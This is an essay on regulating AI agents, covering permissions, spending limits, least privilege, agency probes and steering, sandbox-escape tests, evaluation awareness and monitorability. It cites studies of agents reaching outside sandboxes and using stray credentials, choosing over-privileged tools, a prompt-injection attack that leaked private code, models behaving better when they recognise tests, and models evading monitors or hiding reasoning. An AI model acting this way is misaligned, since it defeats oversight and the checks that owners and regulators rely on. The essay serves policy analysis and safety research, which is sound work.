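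Next, the office gives it a payment tool. A bank transfer takes effect without a person interpreting it, so the environment is no longer mediated. The money is real, so the environment isn't simulated, and the assistant doesn't handle tangible objects, so it doesn't meet the definition of a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an agent that executes market trades worth millions of dollars, but it doesn't clearly fit any of their three environments. Deleting a database and publishing private code are hard to classify for the same reason. One assessor might score small payments E.2, as mediated, while another might score them E.3, as physical.

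The simplest fix is to add a fourth column for direct digital action, with the same scores as the physical column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank physical environments highest because changes there persist, may be irreversible and need no human intermediary. All of this can also be true of a bank transfer. The assistant would then score E.3 with a small payment limit and E.4 with control of the company's main account.

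A law that exempted every agent at E.0, the bottom of the scale, would miss the first step in many data leaks. An agent with read-only access to a confidential inbox can't alter it, but what the agent reads stays in its context and may leak later if somebody gives it a way to send messages.

Assessors could also disagree about whether an effect is minor or intermediate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment, a mathematical measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent has minor impact below 0.33 and comprehensive impact from 0.67. But empowerment depends on how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, not on how much they matter. An agent that can set office lights to thousands of colours could score higher than one that can only approve or reject a £10 million transfer. The matrix is more useful for deciding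 which agents to examine first than for setting a legal threshold, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present it only as initial guidance.

### Reversibility, speed and spending

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve their matrix. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats reversibility as a feature of the task. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is easy to undo, but sending an email, deleting a database or completing a trade is not. The paper recommends stricter controls on authority and liability for tasks that are hard to undo. A permission system can often separate the two kinds of task, because drafting and sending are usually different functions.

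Many actions are reversible only for a limited time. If an agent books a hotel room with free cancellation for 24 hours, the booking is reversible in practice only if somebody checks it within that time. An agent that makes 500 such bookings overnight may leave its deployer too little time to review them, so limiting an agent's speed can keep its actions reversible.

The effect of a spending limit is easier to calculate. Suppose a payment tool allows up to £50 per payment and ten payments a minute, with no limit on the total. If the agent makes bad payments for eight hours before anybody notices, the loss could reach £240,000 (£50 × 10 × 480 minutes). A cap on each payment does little by itself, because the agent can repeat the payment. A total limit of £600 a day would keep each day's loss to £600 at most, however fast the agent works and whatever caused the fault. If somebody checks the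 account only once a week, the loss could reach £4,200 before anyone finds it. In general, the maximum loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices.

A budget that refills gradually also limits sudden losses. If it holds at most £100 and refills at £10 an hour, the agent can spend no more than £100 at once and no more than £340 in any 24 hours (£100 + 24 × £10).

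These limits apply only to money that leaves through the payment tool. An agent limited to £600 a day could still agree by email to a contract worth £60,000. The limits also apply to each agent separately. If 1,000 customers use copies of an agent with the same fault, they could lose a total of £600,000 a day without any copy exceeding its limit. A regulator worried about the total would need to set a second limit on the combined spending of all a deployer's agents.

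### Least privilege as a duty

Under the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists formulated in the 1970s, each user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. A legislature could require deployers to give each agent only the access its task needs and to remove that access when the task ends.

Few organisations meet this standard with conventional software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study which found that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had excessive permissions. A strict duty would therefore put almost every organisation in breach as soon as it took effect.

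Their main example shows why agents make the problem worse. A programmer connects a coding agent to GitHub with a common type of access key. The agent can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the programmer can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open problems in one project. The other permissions are dangerous because anyone can post text in a public project. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack in which an instruction hidden in such text led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish what it found.

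A key restricted to reading that one project would have prevented the attack. But the programmer might next ask the agent to fix a bug, which requires permission to change code, and then to work on another project. With narrow permissions, the agent has to keep asking for more, and people who want to get on with their work tend to approve the requests.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose narrow access when they also have broad access. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. For a question about a calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open the user's email and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that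 each tool could do the job by itself. The agent has up to five turns, during which the low-privilege tools return temporary faults such as connection errors. It fails if it uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all the low-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed in 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10 per cent. Faults made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use a higher-privilege tool. It started with such a tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched after trying one low-privilege tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

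Some of these failures are forgivable, since a person who had tried two tools without success might also try a more powerful one. The scenarios are simpler than real work, where tools are seldom interchangeable, and developers have since released newer models. The agents had permission to use all six tools, so an access control would not have stopped them. The best protection would have been for the deployer to supply only the three tools they needed.

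Ordinary safety training does not reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4 to 10.5 per cent, but the model's rate of unnecessary privilege fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. In a second model, that rate rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent.

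Another option is to tell agents how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege to its description reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried the standard ones. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. Labels are easy to add and a law could reasonably require them, but a deployer that relied on them alone could not count on agents to avoid unnecessarily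 powerful tools.

A least-privilege duty would be easier to meet if permissions expired automatically. In the "elastic" scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose, an agent has a small set of permanent permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each loan uses up part of a budget, with more powerful permissions using more. In their worked example, an agent that has to fix a fault first borrows permission to read the code, then permission to change it for six minutes, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that agents would change what they borrow in response to such a budget. Expiring permissions already exist, however, as GitHub offers keys that last an hour and work only for named projects.

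### What users can control

To meet such a duty, a deployer needs products with suitable controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. It found that they tended either to ask the user for permission constantly or to let an AI model decide, with little explanation.

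With its "Needs approval" setting switched on, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical record showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, users could not withdraw access to a folder within the app once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, and it opened Gmail without the approval that the chat mode required. Codex did better, with an automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

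Companies change such products often, so some of these faults may already be gone. Michael and Roesner had no access to the internal code and could only infer how the products make decisions. But they found the faults with ordinary accounts, which suggests a consumer regulator could cheaply check whether a permission setting works as labeled and whether users can withdraw access.

Researchers have not solved the design problem either. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three features: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement by ordinary code with predictable results. None had all three, and only six clearly allowed users to change or withdraw permissions later. A law requiring all of these features would set a standard that none of the reviewed systems meets.

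### Agents inside AI companies

The most capable agents often work inside the companies that develop them before any customer can use them. Duties that begin when a company releases a product come too late for these agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies are transferring research work to these agents, in some cases with permissions like an employee's. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

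About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human work. People see very little of this activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

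Computing power is one of the most important resources such agents can use, because it lets them train and test other models. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent with authority over it could, for example, improve its own hacking skills to get around the company's safeguards. They include approving a costly training run or a larger set of experiments among the decisions that would be hard to reverse if wrong.

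Computing allowances add up across agents, as payment limits do. Suppose each of 30,000 agents could use one specialised chip for ten hours a day without approval. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, their combined 300,000 chip-hours would provide about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day. Agents that pooled their allowances could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks. The allowance is invented, but it shows why a regulator should ask how much computing power agents can use together without approval, as well as how much each can use alone.

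Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to define what companies must report about such delegation, because companies now choose what to publish and how to measure it. The evidence supports this modest request. Their more alarming claims deserve somewhat less weight. Because Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, they conclude that agents are taking over important decisions, including those about safety and release. Yet they also report that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. Their worst scenarios require an agent that both has broad permissions and works against its company's aims, but a company that can't rule out such an agent has good reason to limit what its agents can do.

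### Permissions that combine

Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. The attack on GitHub users needed an agent that could read text from strangers, access private data and publish. Each of these permissions is useful and common, so a regulator that checked them separately would find nothing wrong.

Checking every combination of tools is impractical, since the GitHub agent's 40 tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is easier to label each tool by whether it brings in untrusted text, reads sensitive data, or can communicate with outsiders or change things, and then forbid an agent to combine all three capabilities in one session. Meta has published a rule of this kind, and the elastic scheme adopts it. The scheme also records what the agent has read, because that information stays in the agent's context after it returns a permission. In a simulated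 attack on a user with 48 private projects, the budget ran out after the agent had gained access to eight of them, but the ban on combining all three capabilities stopped it from publishing anything.

Tools and permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve another agent's access. Similarly, suppose one agent can save files in a shared folder and a second agent pays the invoices in that folder. The first agent has no payment tool, but it can cause a payment by saving a false invoice.

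Parisel's method is to draw a map of such influence. It links two agents if one can write where the other reads, or if they can message each other, provided that their permissions together span enough of the organisation. The span between two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1)

where *D* is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If two resources have nothing in common but the company itself, *D* is 0 and *d* is 0.5 × *F*. For two resources in the same department, *D* is 1 and *d* is only 0.125 × *F*. An auditor then treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

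The map shows an auditor where problems might arise, but doesn't prove that they will. It also depends on a threshold that the company chooses. If the threshold is low and most agents can message one another, the map will connect nearly all of them and be of little use to the auditor. The formula also doesn't account for what an agent does with a resource, so reading a file and overwriting it count the same. But Parisel's basic point is right for a law about permissions, which should require deployers to review their agents as a group whenever the agents share files or messages.

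### Access that nobody meant to give

An agent may be able to do more than its granted permissions allow. A password may be in a file the agent can read, or a tool may use a key that gives more access than its description suggests. A skilled agent may also find a flaw in the software meant to contain it. A regulator therefore may not learn everything an agent can reach by reading its configuration, although Osmond and Jego write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its prompt, its tool permissions and the code around it. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies' internal agents have already tried to hack government websites and other firms.

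Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any key or tool it can reach. Their scheme's guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the component that issues permissions, which they call their most demanding assumption.

The law could also use effective authority. A trigger based on the ability to make payments, for instance, would cover an agent that can reach a payment key, even if nobody meant it to have one. Deployers would then have a reason to search for stray keys before they start an agent. An inspector could hire a security tester to work from the agent's account and see what they can reach. This would cost more than reading a list of permissions, and even if the tester got nowhere, a better hacker might succeed. Permissions therefore can't entirely replace tests of capability, because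 an agent's configuration reveals less about what it can reach as the agent gets better at breaking into systems.

### Toolmakers outside the law

Many of an agent's tools come from companies that made neither the model nor the agent. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study that counted tens of thousands of servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of these tools are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. For these companies, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The EU's AI Office may write voluntary standard terms for these contracts. This arrangement doesn't apply to agents that aren't high-risk.

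One option is to make the deployer responsible for the tools it chooses, as a restaurant is responsible for its ingredients. This gives an injured customer somebody to sue, but the deployer may not be able to control the agent's permissions. For example, if a tool accepts only access keys that cover every project, no deployer can limit its agent to a single project.

Toolmakers could therefore have light duties to describe accurately what each tool can do, offer a read-only version where that makes sense, and let deployers withdraw access. Many tools are free programs written by volunteers, who might stop publishing them if the law exposed them to large claims, so a legislature could limit the duties to companies that sell tools or run them as a service. Some toolmakers, such as the banks behind payment tools, already have stricter duties under other laws. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest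 that lawmakers look to financial regulation, contract and tort for rules about an agent's surroundings.

### The cost of strict limits

An agent that must stop and ask for approval is slower, and sometimes useless. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Competition gives companies a strong reason to remove these delays. Strict rules about combinations also block legitimate work. If a programmer wants an agent to read strangers' comments on a public project and then move some private code into it, the agent needs all three of the properties that the rule forbids together.

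Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would let the owner approve such a case as an exception. That works only while exceptions are rare, because people will approve common ones as readily as they approve everything else, and the rule will then protect nobody. A deployer could instead divide the job between two agents, one of which reads the comments and passes only a checked list of changes to the other. This is safer, but somebody has to design and maintain it.

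The burden of a least-privilege duty also depends on where the agent works. In an isolated copy of a company's systems, with invented customers and no outside connection, an agent can have nearly every permission without endangering anyone. The duty could exempt such environments, provided the deployer had tested the isolation. In live systems, the duty could be light for reading public information and making changes that a colleague can undo, and strict for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A small firm whose agent only drafts replies would then have to do almost nothing to comply, but it would have to set a spending limit on the day it gave the agent a payment card.

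## Behavioural tendencies as targets

An agent's behavioural tendencies are the ways it is inclined to act across situations. Two agents with equally capable models and the same permissions can respond differently to an obstacle. If a login fails, one may report the problem while the other looks for a colleague's password. Regulators could measure these tendencies by counting what agents do in tests or by examining the numbers a model computes as it works.

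Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose targeting an agent's internal properties. They argue that current benchmarks do not separate an agent's intelligence from its agency, and that agency is the source of behaviour such as deception and resistance to shutdown. If so, even a very capable system could be fairly safe as long as its agency stayed low.

### Three dimensions of agency

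Boddy and Joseph looked for features that recur in definitions of agency from biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science and chose three as a starting point.

*Preference rigidity* is how far a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. A travel agent with high rigidity might pick the cheapest hotel even for a honeymoon. *Independent operation* is how far the system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. For example, it might assume that a flight at four in the morning is acceptable. *Goal persistence* is how far the system keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail. If a fare rises, for example, it might look for a cheaper hotel to stay within the budget.

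Boddy and Joseph recommend setting the levels of these properties according to the agent's job. They think an agent that helps run critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that it is reliable. A research assistant could have more independence, but should still have low rigidity so that it responds to guidance.

Chai and Railton (2025) think agency and intelligence are harder to separate. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, they describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and argue that acting is one of the main ways a system becomes intelligent. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human guidance. If they are right, reducing a model's agency could also make it less capable. But Boddy and Joseph's three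 dimensions are narrower than these capacities. A clever person can give up easily, and perhaps a clever model can too. Only experiments can show whether the dimensions are separate inside a real model.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a trait from these numbers. To make a probe for persistence, they would record the numbers while the model works through scenarios in which an agent keeps trying and others in which it gives up. They would then find a weight for each number so that the weighted total is high when the agent persists and low when it doesn't.

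The idea comes from earlier work on chatbots, in which Chen and colleagues used probes to read a model's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. They also gave users sliders to change those assumptions. Boddy and Joseph propose similar "agency sliders", which would alter the model's internal state as it runs:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at a chosen layer, and the arrow means that the software replaces *h* with the result on the right. The direction *v* is a list of the same length that specifies how much to change each number to increase the trait. The strength *α* is a single number that multiplies every entry in *v*. A positive *α* should increase the trait and a negative one should reduce it.

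Suppose a model's state had only three numbers, *h* = (2, 1, 3), instead of the thousands that real models use at each layer, and a persistence probe used the weights (1, −1, 0.5). The score would be 2 − 1 + 1.5, or 2.5. If *v* is the same as the weights and *α* is −1, adding *αv* to *h* gives (1, 2, 2.5), and the score falls to 0.25. If the probe measures something that causes persistence, the agent should now give up sooner.

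In the full proposal, someone sets a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and a controller adjusts *α* until a separate probe gives the desired score. Boddy and Joseph scale *α* so that a value of 1 shifts this score by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the score normally varies across a set of test scenarios. They therefore expect a slider setting to mean the same thing on every model. That seems doubtful, because a standard deviation describes variation within one model. One standard deviation could be a large change in a model whose persistence varies a lot and a tiny one in a model that nearly always behaves the same way.

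The controller also targets the probe's score, which is only a proxy for behaviour. If the probe measures something that merely accompanies persistence, the score can reach its target without changing the agent's behaviour. Boddy and Joseph try to avoid this by choosing the layers where an intervention has the largest effect on behaviour. Their paper proposes this method but does not test it, and they say it still needs empirical validation.

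### Four rules based on agency

Boddy and Joseph suggest four ways regulators could use such measurements. The simplest is mandatory testing before release, similar to crash tests for cars. The tests would check whether a high-risk agent stays controllable and within its stated level of agency under adversarial conditions.

Regulators could also limit agency by sector. A hospital and a video game company might use the same model, but the hospital's agent would have to run at a lower agency setting. Boddy and Joseph suggest basing the limits on a uniform scheme such as the AI Act's risk categories. Most deployers reach commercial models through an online service and can't alter the models' internal state, so the hospital could comply only if the developer offered the setting.

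Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency, especially in sensitive sectors, and less for those with good safety mechanisms. Regulators would require a minimum level of cover and the disclosure of risks, and leave much else to the market. Boddy and Joseph point out that car insurers helped to bring about airbags. But car insurers had decades of accident records. Suppose 1 per cent of high-agency agents and 0.4 per cent of low-agency agents cause a £500,000 loss each year. The fair annual premiums, ignoring overheads, would be £5,000 and £2,000. An insurer that covered 1,000 of each would expect ten claims a year from the first group and four from the second, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. By the time it had enough claims to be sure, developers would probably have replaced the models. Copies of one model may also fail together, and losses that arrive all at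 once are much harder to insure.

The strictest rule is a hard ceiling on agency. Developers could not continue developing or deploying a system that exceeded it. Boddy and Joseph compare the ceiling to emission standards and limits on nuclear material, and argue that it is justified because even a small chance of catastrophe is intolerable. A ceiling needs a more reliable measure of agency than the other three rules do, because a measurement error could ban a harmless product or permit a dangerous one. It also needs either a way to combine three dimensions into one level or a separate limit for each, and Boddy and Joseph leave that choice open.

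### An experiment with steering

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports an experiment close to what Boddy and Joseph had in mind. Yap trained probes on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a freely downloadable model, for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference to the user, and attitude to risk. Yap then gave the model 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Each scenario ran once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in total.

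Steering had a strong effect on autonomy. Without it, 78 per cent of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy direction at double strength, 5 per cent were, and the model began running code, which it had never done before. Tool calls other than questions rose from an average of 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. But at five times the strength, the model stopped using tools altogether.

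Results were weaker for the other traits. In the table, the probe's fit is 1 if it predicts the trait perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing. The effect is the increase in tool calls, excluding questions to the user, at the best setting, measured in standard deviations.

| Trait | Probe's fit | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Attitude to risk | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.79 | 0.39 |
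| Deference | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.28 (not statistically significant) |

One probe predicted the model's attitude to risk about as well as another predicted how readily it used tools, but steering the model along the risk probe's direction only made it do less. Regulators therefore need more than predictive accuracy before they rely on a probe, because by that measure the two probes looked equally trustworthy.

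All five directions also mainly changed whether the model acted or asked. Even the direction trained on deference made the model consult the user less, and the persistence direction at double strength made the model take fewer turns. Boddy and Joseph's infrastructure agent, with low independence and high persistence, may therefore be hard to produce with sliders. A regulator who moved one slider might change something else.

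These findings come from one model, and some of the measurements are crude. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model asked the user no questions, even if it also did nothing else. The scenarios lasted at most five turns, which is little time to observe persistence. A longer test might find a usable persistence direction. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering is unreliable elsewhere too, with success varying across behaviours and tasks.

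A ceiling enforced by steering could work only for models that stay on the developer's own computers, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can steer the tendency back up. The computing for the whole experiment cost about $250, and Yap points out that the same technique could override a model's safety-relevant deference.

### Counting what agents do

Tests from the outside avoid these problems because they measure behaviour directly. A tester can give an agent an ordinary task with an opportunity to break the rules, and count how often the agent breaks them.

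Anthropic does this with sandboxes that it has deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop from 39 per cent is far too large to be noise. A regulator can't conclude anything from the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent, because a tester would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

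A low rate can still produce many violations. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents working inside Anthropic had one such opportunity a month, a rate of 3.1 per cent would mean about 930 violations a month.

The rate also depends on what testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that places something useful just outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to do something misaligned much less often than earlier models. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of cases and misused what they found there in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Under a legal maximum of 5 per cent for "leaving the sandbox", all of these models would fail if every step outside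 counted and pass if only misuse did.

It isn't obvious whether a regulator should count how often agents leave their sandbox or how often they misuse what they find outside it. Looking around outside an unsecured sandbox does little damage by itself, and an agent may not realise where the sandbox ends. But an agent has to get out before it can do anything worse, and the misuse rate depends on what the tester happened to leave outside. A regulator could require developers to report both rates.

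The deployer's choices also affect how a model behaves. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report a weakness, cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. Such a reduction would lower a rate of 25 per cent to 1 per cent without any change to the model. A tendency measured in one set-up is therefore a poor trigger for legal duties, because the same model could be covered at one company and exempt at another. It works better as something the developer must test for in several set-ups, including the worst one it allows its customers to use.

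### Useful persistence

Limiting persistence in general would also remove much of what people want from an agent. The travel agent that gave up when the fare rose would be of little use, and Boddy and Joseph themselves want high persistence in critical infrastructure. Chai and Railton make the same point about agency as a whole, arguing that the features that let a system solve problems also create distinctive risks.

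Whether persistence is harmful depends on the situation. An agent should usually try again or use another site if a website is down, but it should stop and tell somebody if the website refuses access because the agent lacks permission. An agent with a high score for general persistence might handle both cases correctly, while one with a low score might give up on the broken website and still use a password it happened to find.

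Narrow tendencies are therefore better targets than broad traits. A regulator could measure how often an agent works around an explicit refusal, or how often it falsely reports having finished a job. Yang and colleagues' experiment with high- and low-privilege tools begins to do this, although its obstacles were faults, not refusals. A good test would include both. It would penalise an agent for giving up at a fault as well as for ignoring a refusal, since otherwise developers could pass with agents that stop at every obstacle.

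### Models that recognise a test

An agent may recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

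A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test shaped a real choice by examining models' internal states during its own behavioural audits. It judged that this had happened in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a blogger on the forum LessWrong, objects that the wording of these results is confusing and that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

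That missing estimate could matter a great deal. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *r* its rate of violations when it recognises a test, and *u* its rate when it doesn't. The rate that testers observe is

*observed rate* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose the observed rate is 3.1 per cent. If recognition makes no difference, *r* and *u* are both 3.1 per cent and the test is accurate. But if the model recognises 96 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, *u* is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78 per cent. This case is extreme and unlikely, and the 3.1 and 96 per cent figures come from different tests. But it shows that a low rate of violations in tests is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, unless somebody also knows how recognition changes its behaviour.

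Recent models behave better in tests than earlier ones, but they are also more likely to recognise them. Anthropic reported both changes in a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, which improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but said it suspected a test much more often than earlier models did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of better training or because they recognise tests. Better training could explain all of the improvement, some of it or, at worst, very little.

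To address this, testers can make tests more realistic or base them on recordings of real work. They can also use steering to weaken a model's recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes, which may be a better use of steering than agency sliders. A regulator could require developers to report results separately for runs in which the model did and didn't appear to recognise the test, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

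Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated an evaluation in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. In the recreations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Failing a test of this kind is good reason to worry, but passing is only weak reassurance. In a capability test, by contrast, success is stronger evidence than failure.

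### Less reasoning to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. For the last couple of years, evaluators have been able to read this reasoning, or have another AI system read it, to help check why a model behaved as it did. If an agent stops at a refusal because it suspects a test, the reasoning may show that.

Models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down its working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models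 leave content out in ordinary use. In simulated tests with safeguards switched off, recent models also more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that some properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. This strengthens the case for probes, since a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down still has an internal state to examine. But it also makes probes harder to check, because researchers have less written reasoning to compare them with. Developers may also train models until a particular probe gives a good score, which could teach a model to represent the trait differently without changing its behaviour. If a law relied on probes, the regulator would need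 some that developers had never trained against.

### Access to the evidence

Neither kind of measurement is much use to a regulator that has to rely on the company's report of the result. To run a test from the outside, the regulator needs at least a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and to run a probe it needs the model's internal numbers, which companies keep secret because those numbers could help a rival copy the model.

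Outside reviewers often have much less to work with. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions. METR kept all its conclusions and expects better terms in future. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges limits in its evidence, warning that tendencies might change suddenly as models grow and that test awareness may be more common than it believes. A reviewer who sees only the report can't investigate either possibility.

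A regulator could do better without holding a copy of the model. It could send inspectors to run their own tests and probes on the developer's computers and take away only the results. The law would have to guarantee this access, because a company that can withdraw it has too much influence over what inspectors publish.

### Checking tests against ordinary use

An agent is less likely to suspect that it is being tested when it is doing a customer's accounts than when it is in a laboratory. Telemetry from real use is therefore the best check on whether test results carry over. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* similarly describes oversight as auditing a model's tendencies before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

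A regulator could ask the developer to predict, before release, how often its agents will work around a refusal in normal use. The developer would then count such cases in its records for three months and publish both figures. If it predicted 3 per cent from its tests and then counted 10, the tests would be unrepresentative and the developer would have to improve them. Repeated comparisons would show which tests give accurate predictions. So far, companies have published little that would allow such comparisons.

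The largest such search covered mostly tests and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems without authorisation. A filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it didn't include all the transcripts with internet access. A regulator should therefore ask how a company chose the records it searched as well as what it found in them.

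A large number of records can also be misleading, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the agent had an opportunity to break the rule. If it had *n* independent opportunities and took none, a regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than 3/*n* of such opportunities. That limit is 1 per cent for 300 opportunities but 10 per cent for 30, even if the 30 came from 481 million transcripts.

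Telemetry also has gaps. A monitor counts only the violations it detects, and AISI's findings suggest that it may detect fewer of them as models improve. Developers don't receive records from people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and customers can reasonably object to a company reading their work. Even so, a developer with millions of customers could learn a lot by reviewing a small sample of records from customers who consent.

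### An AI without goals

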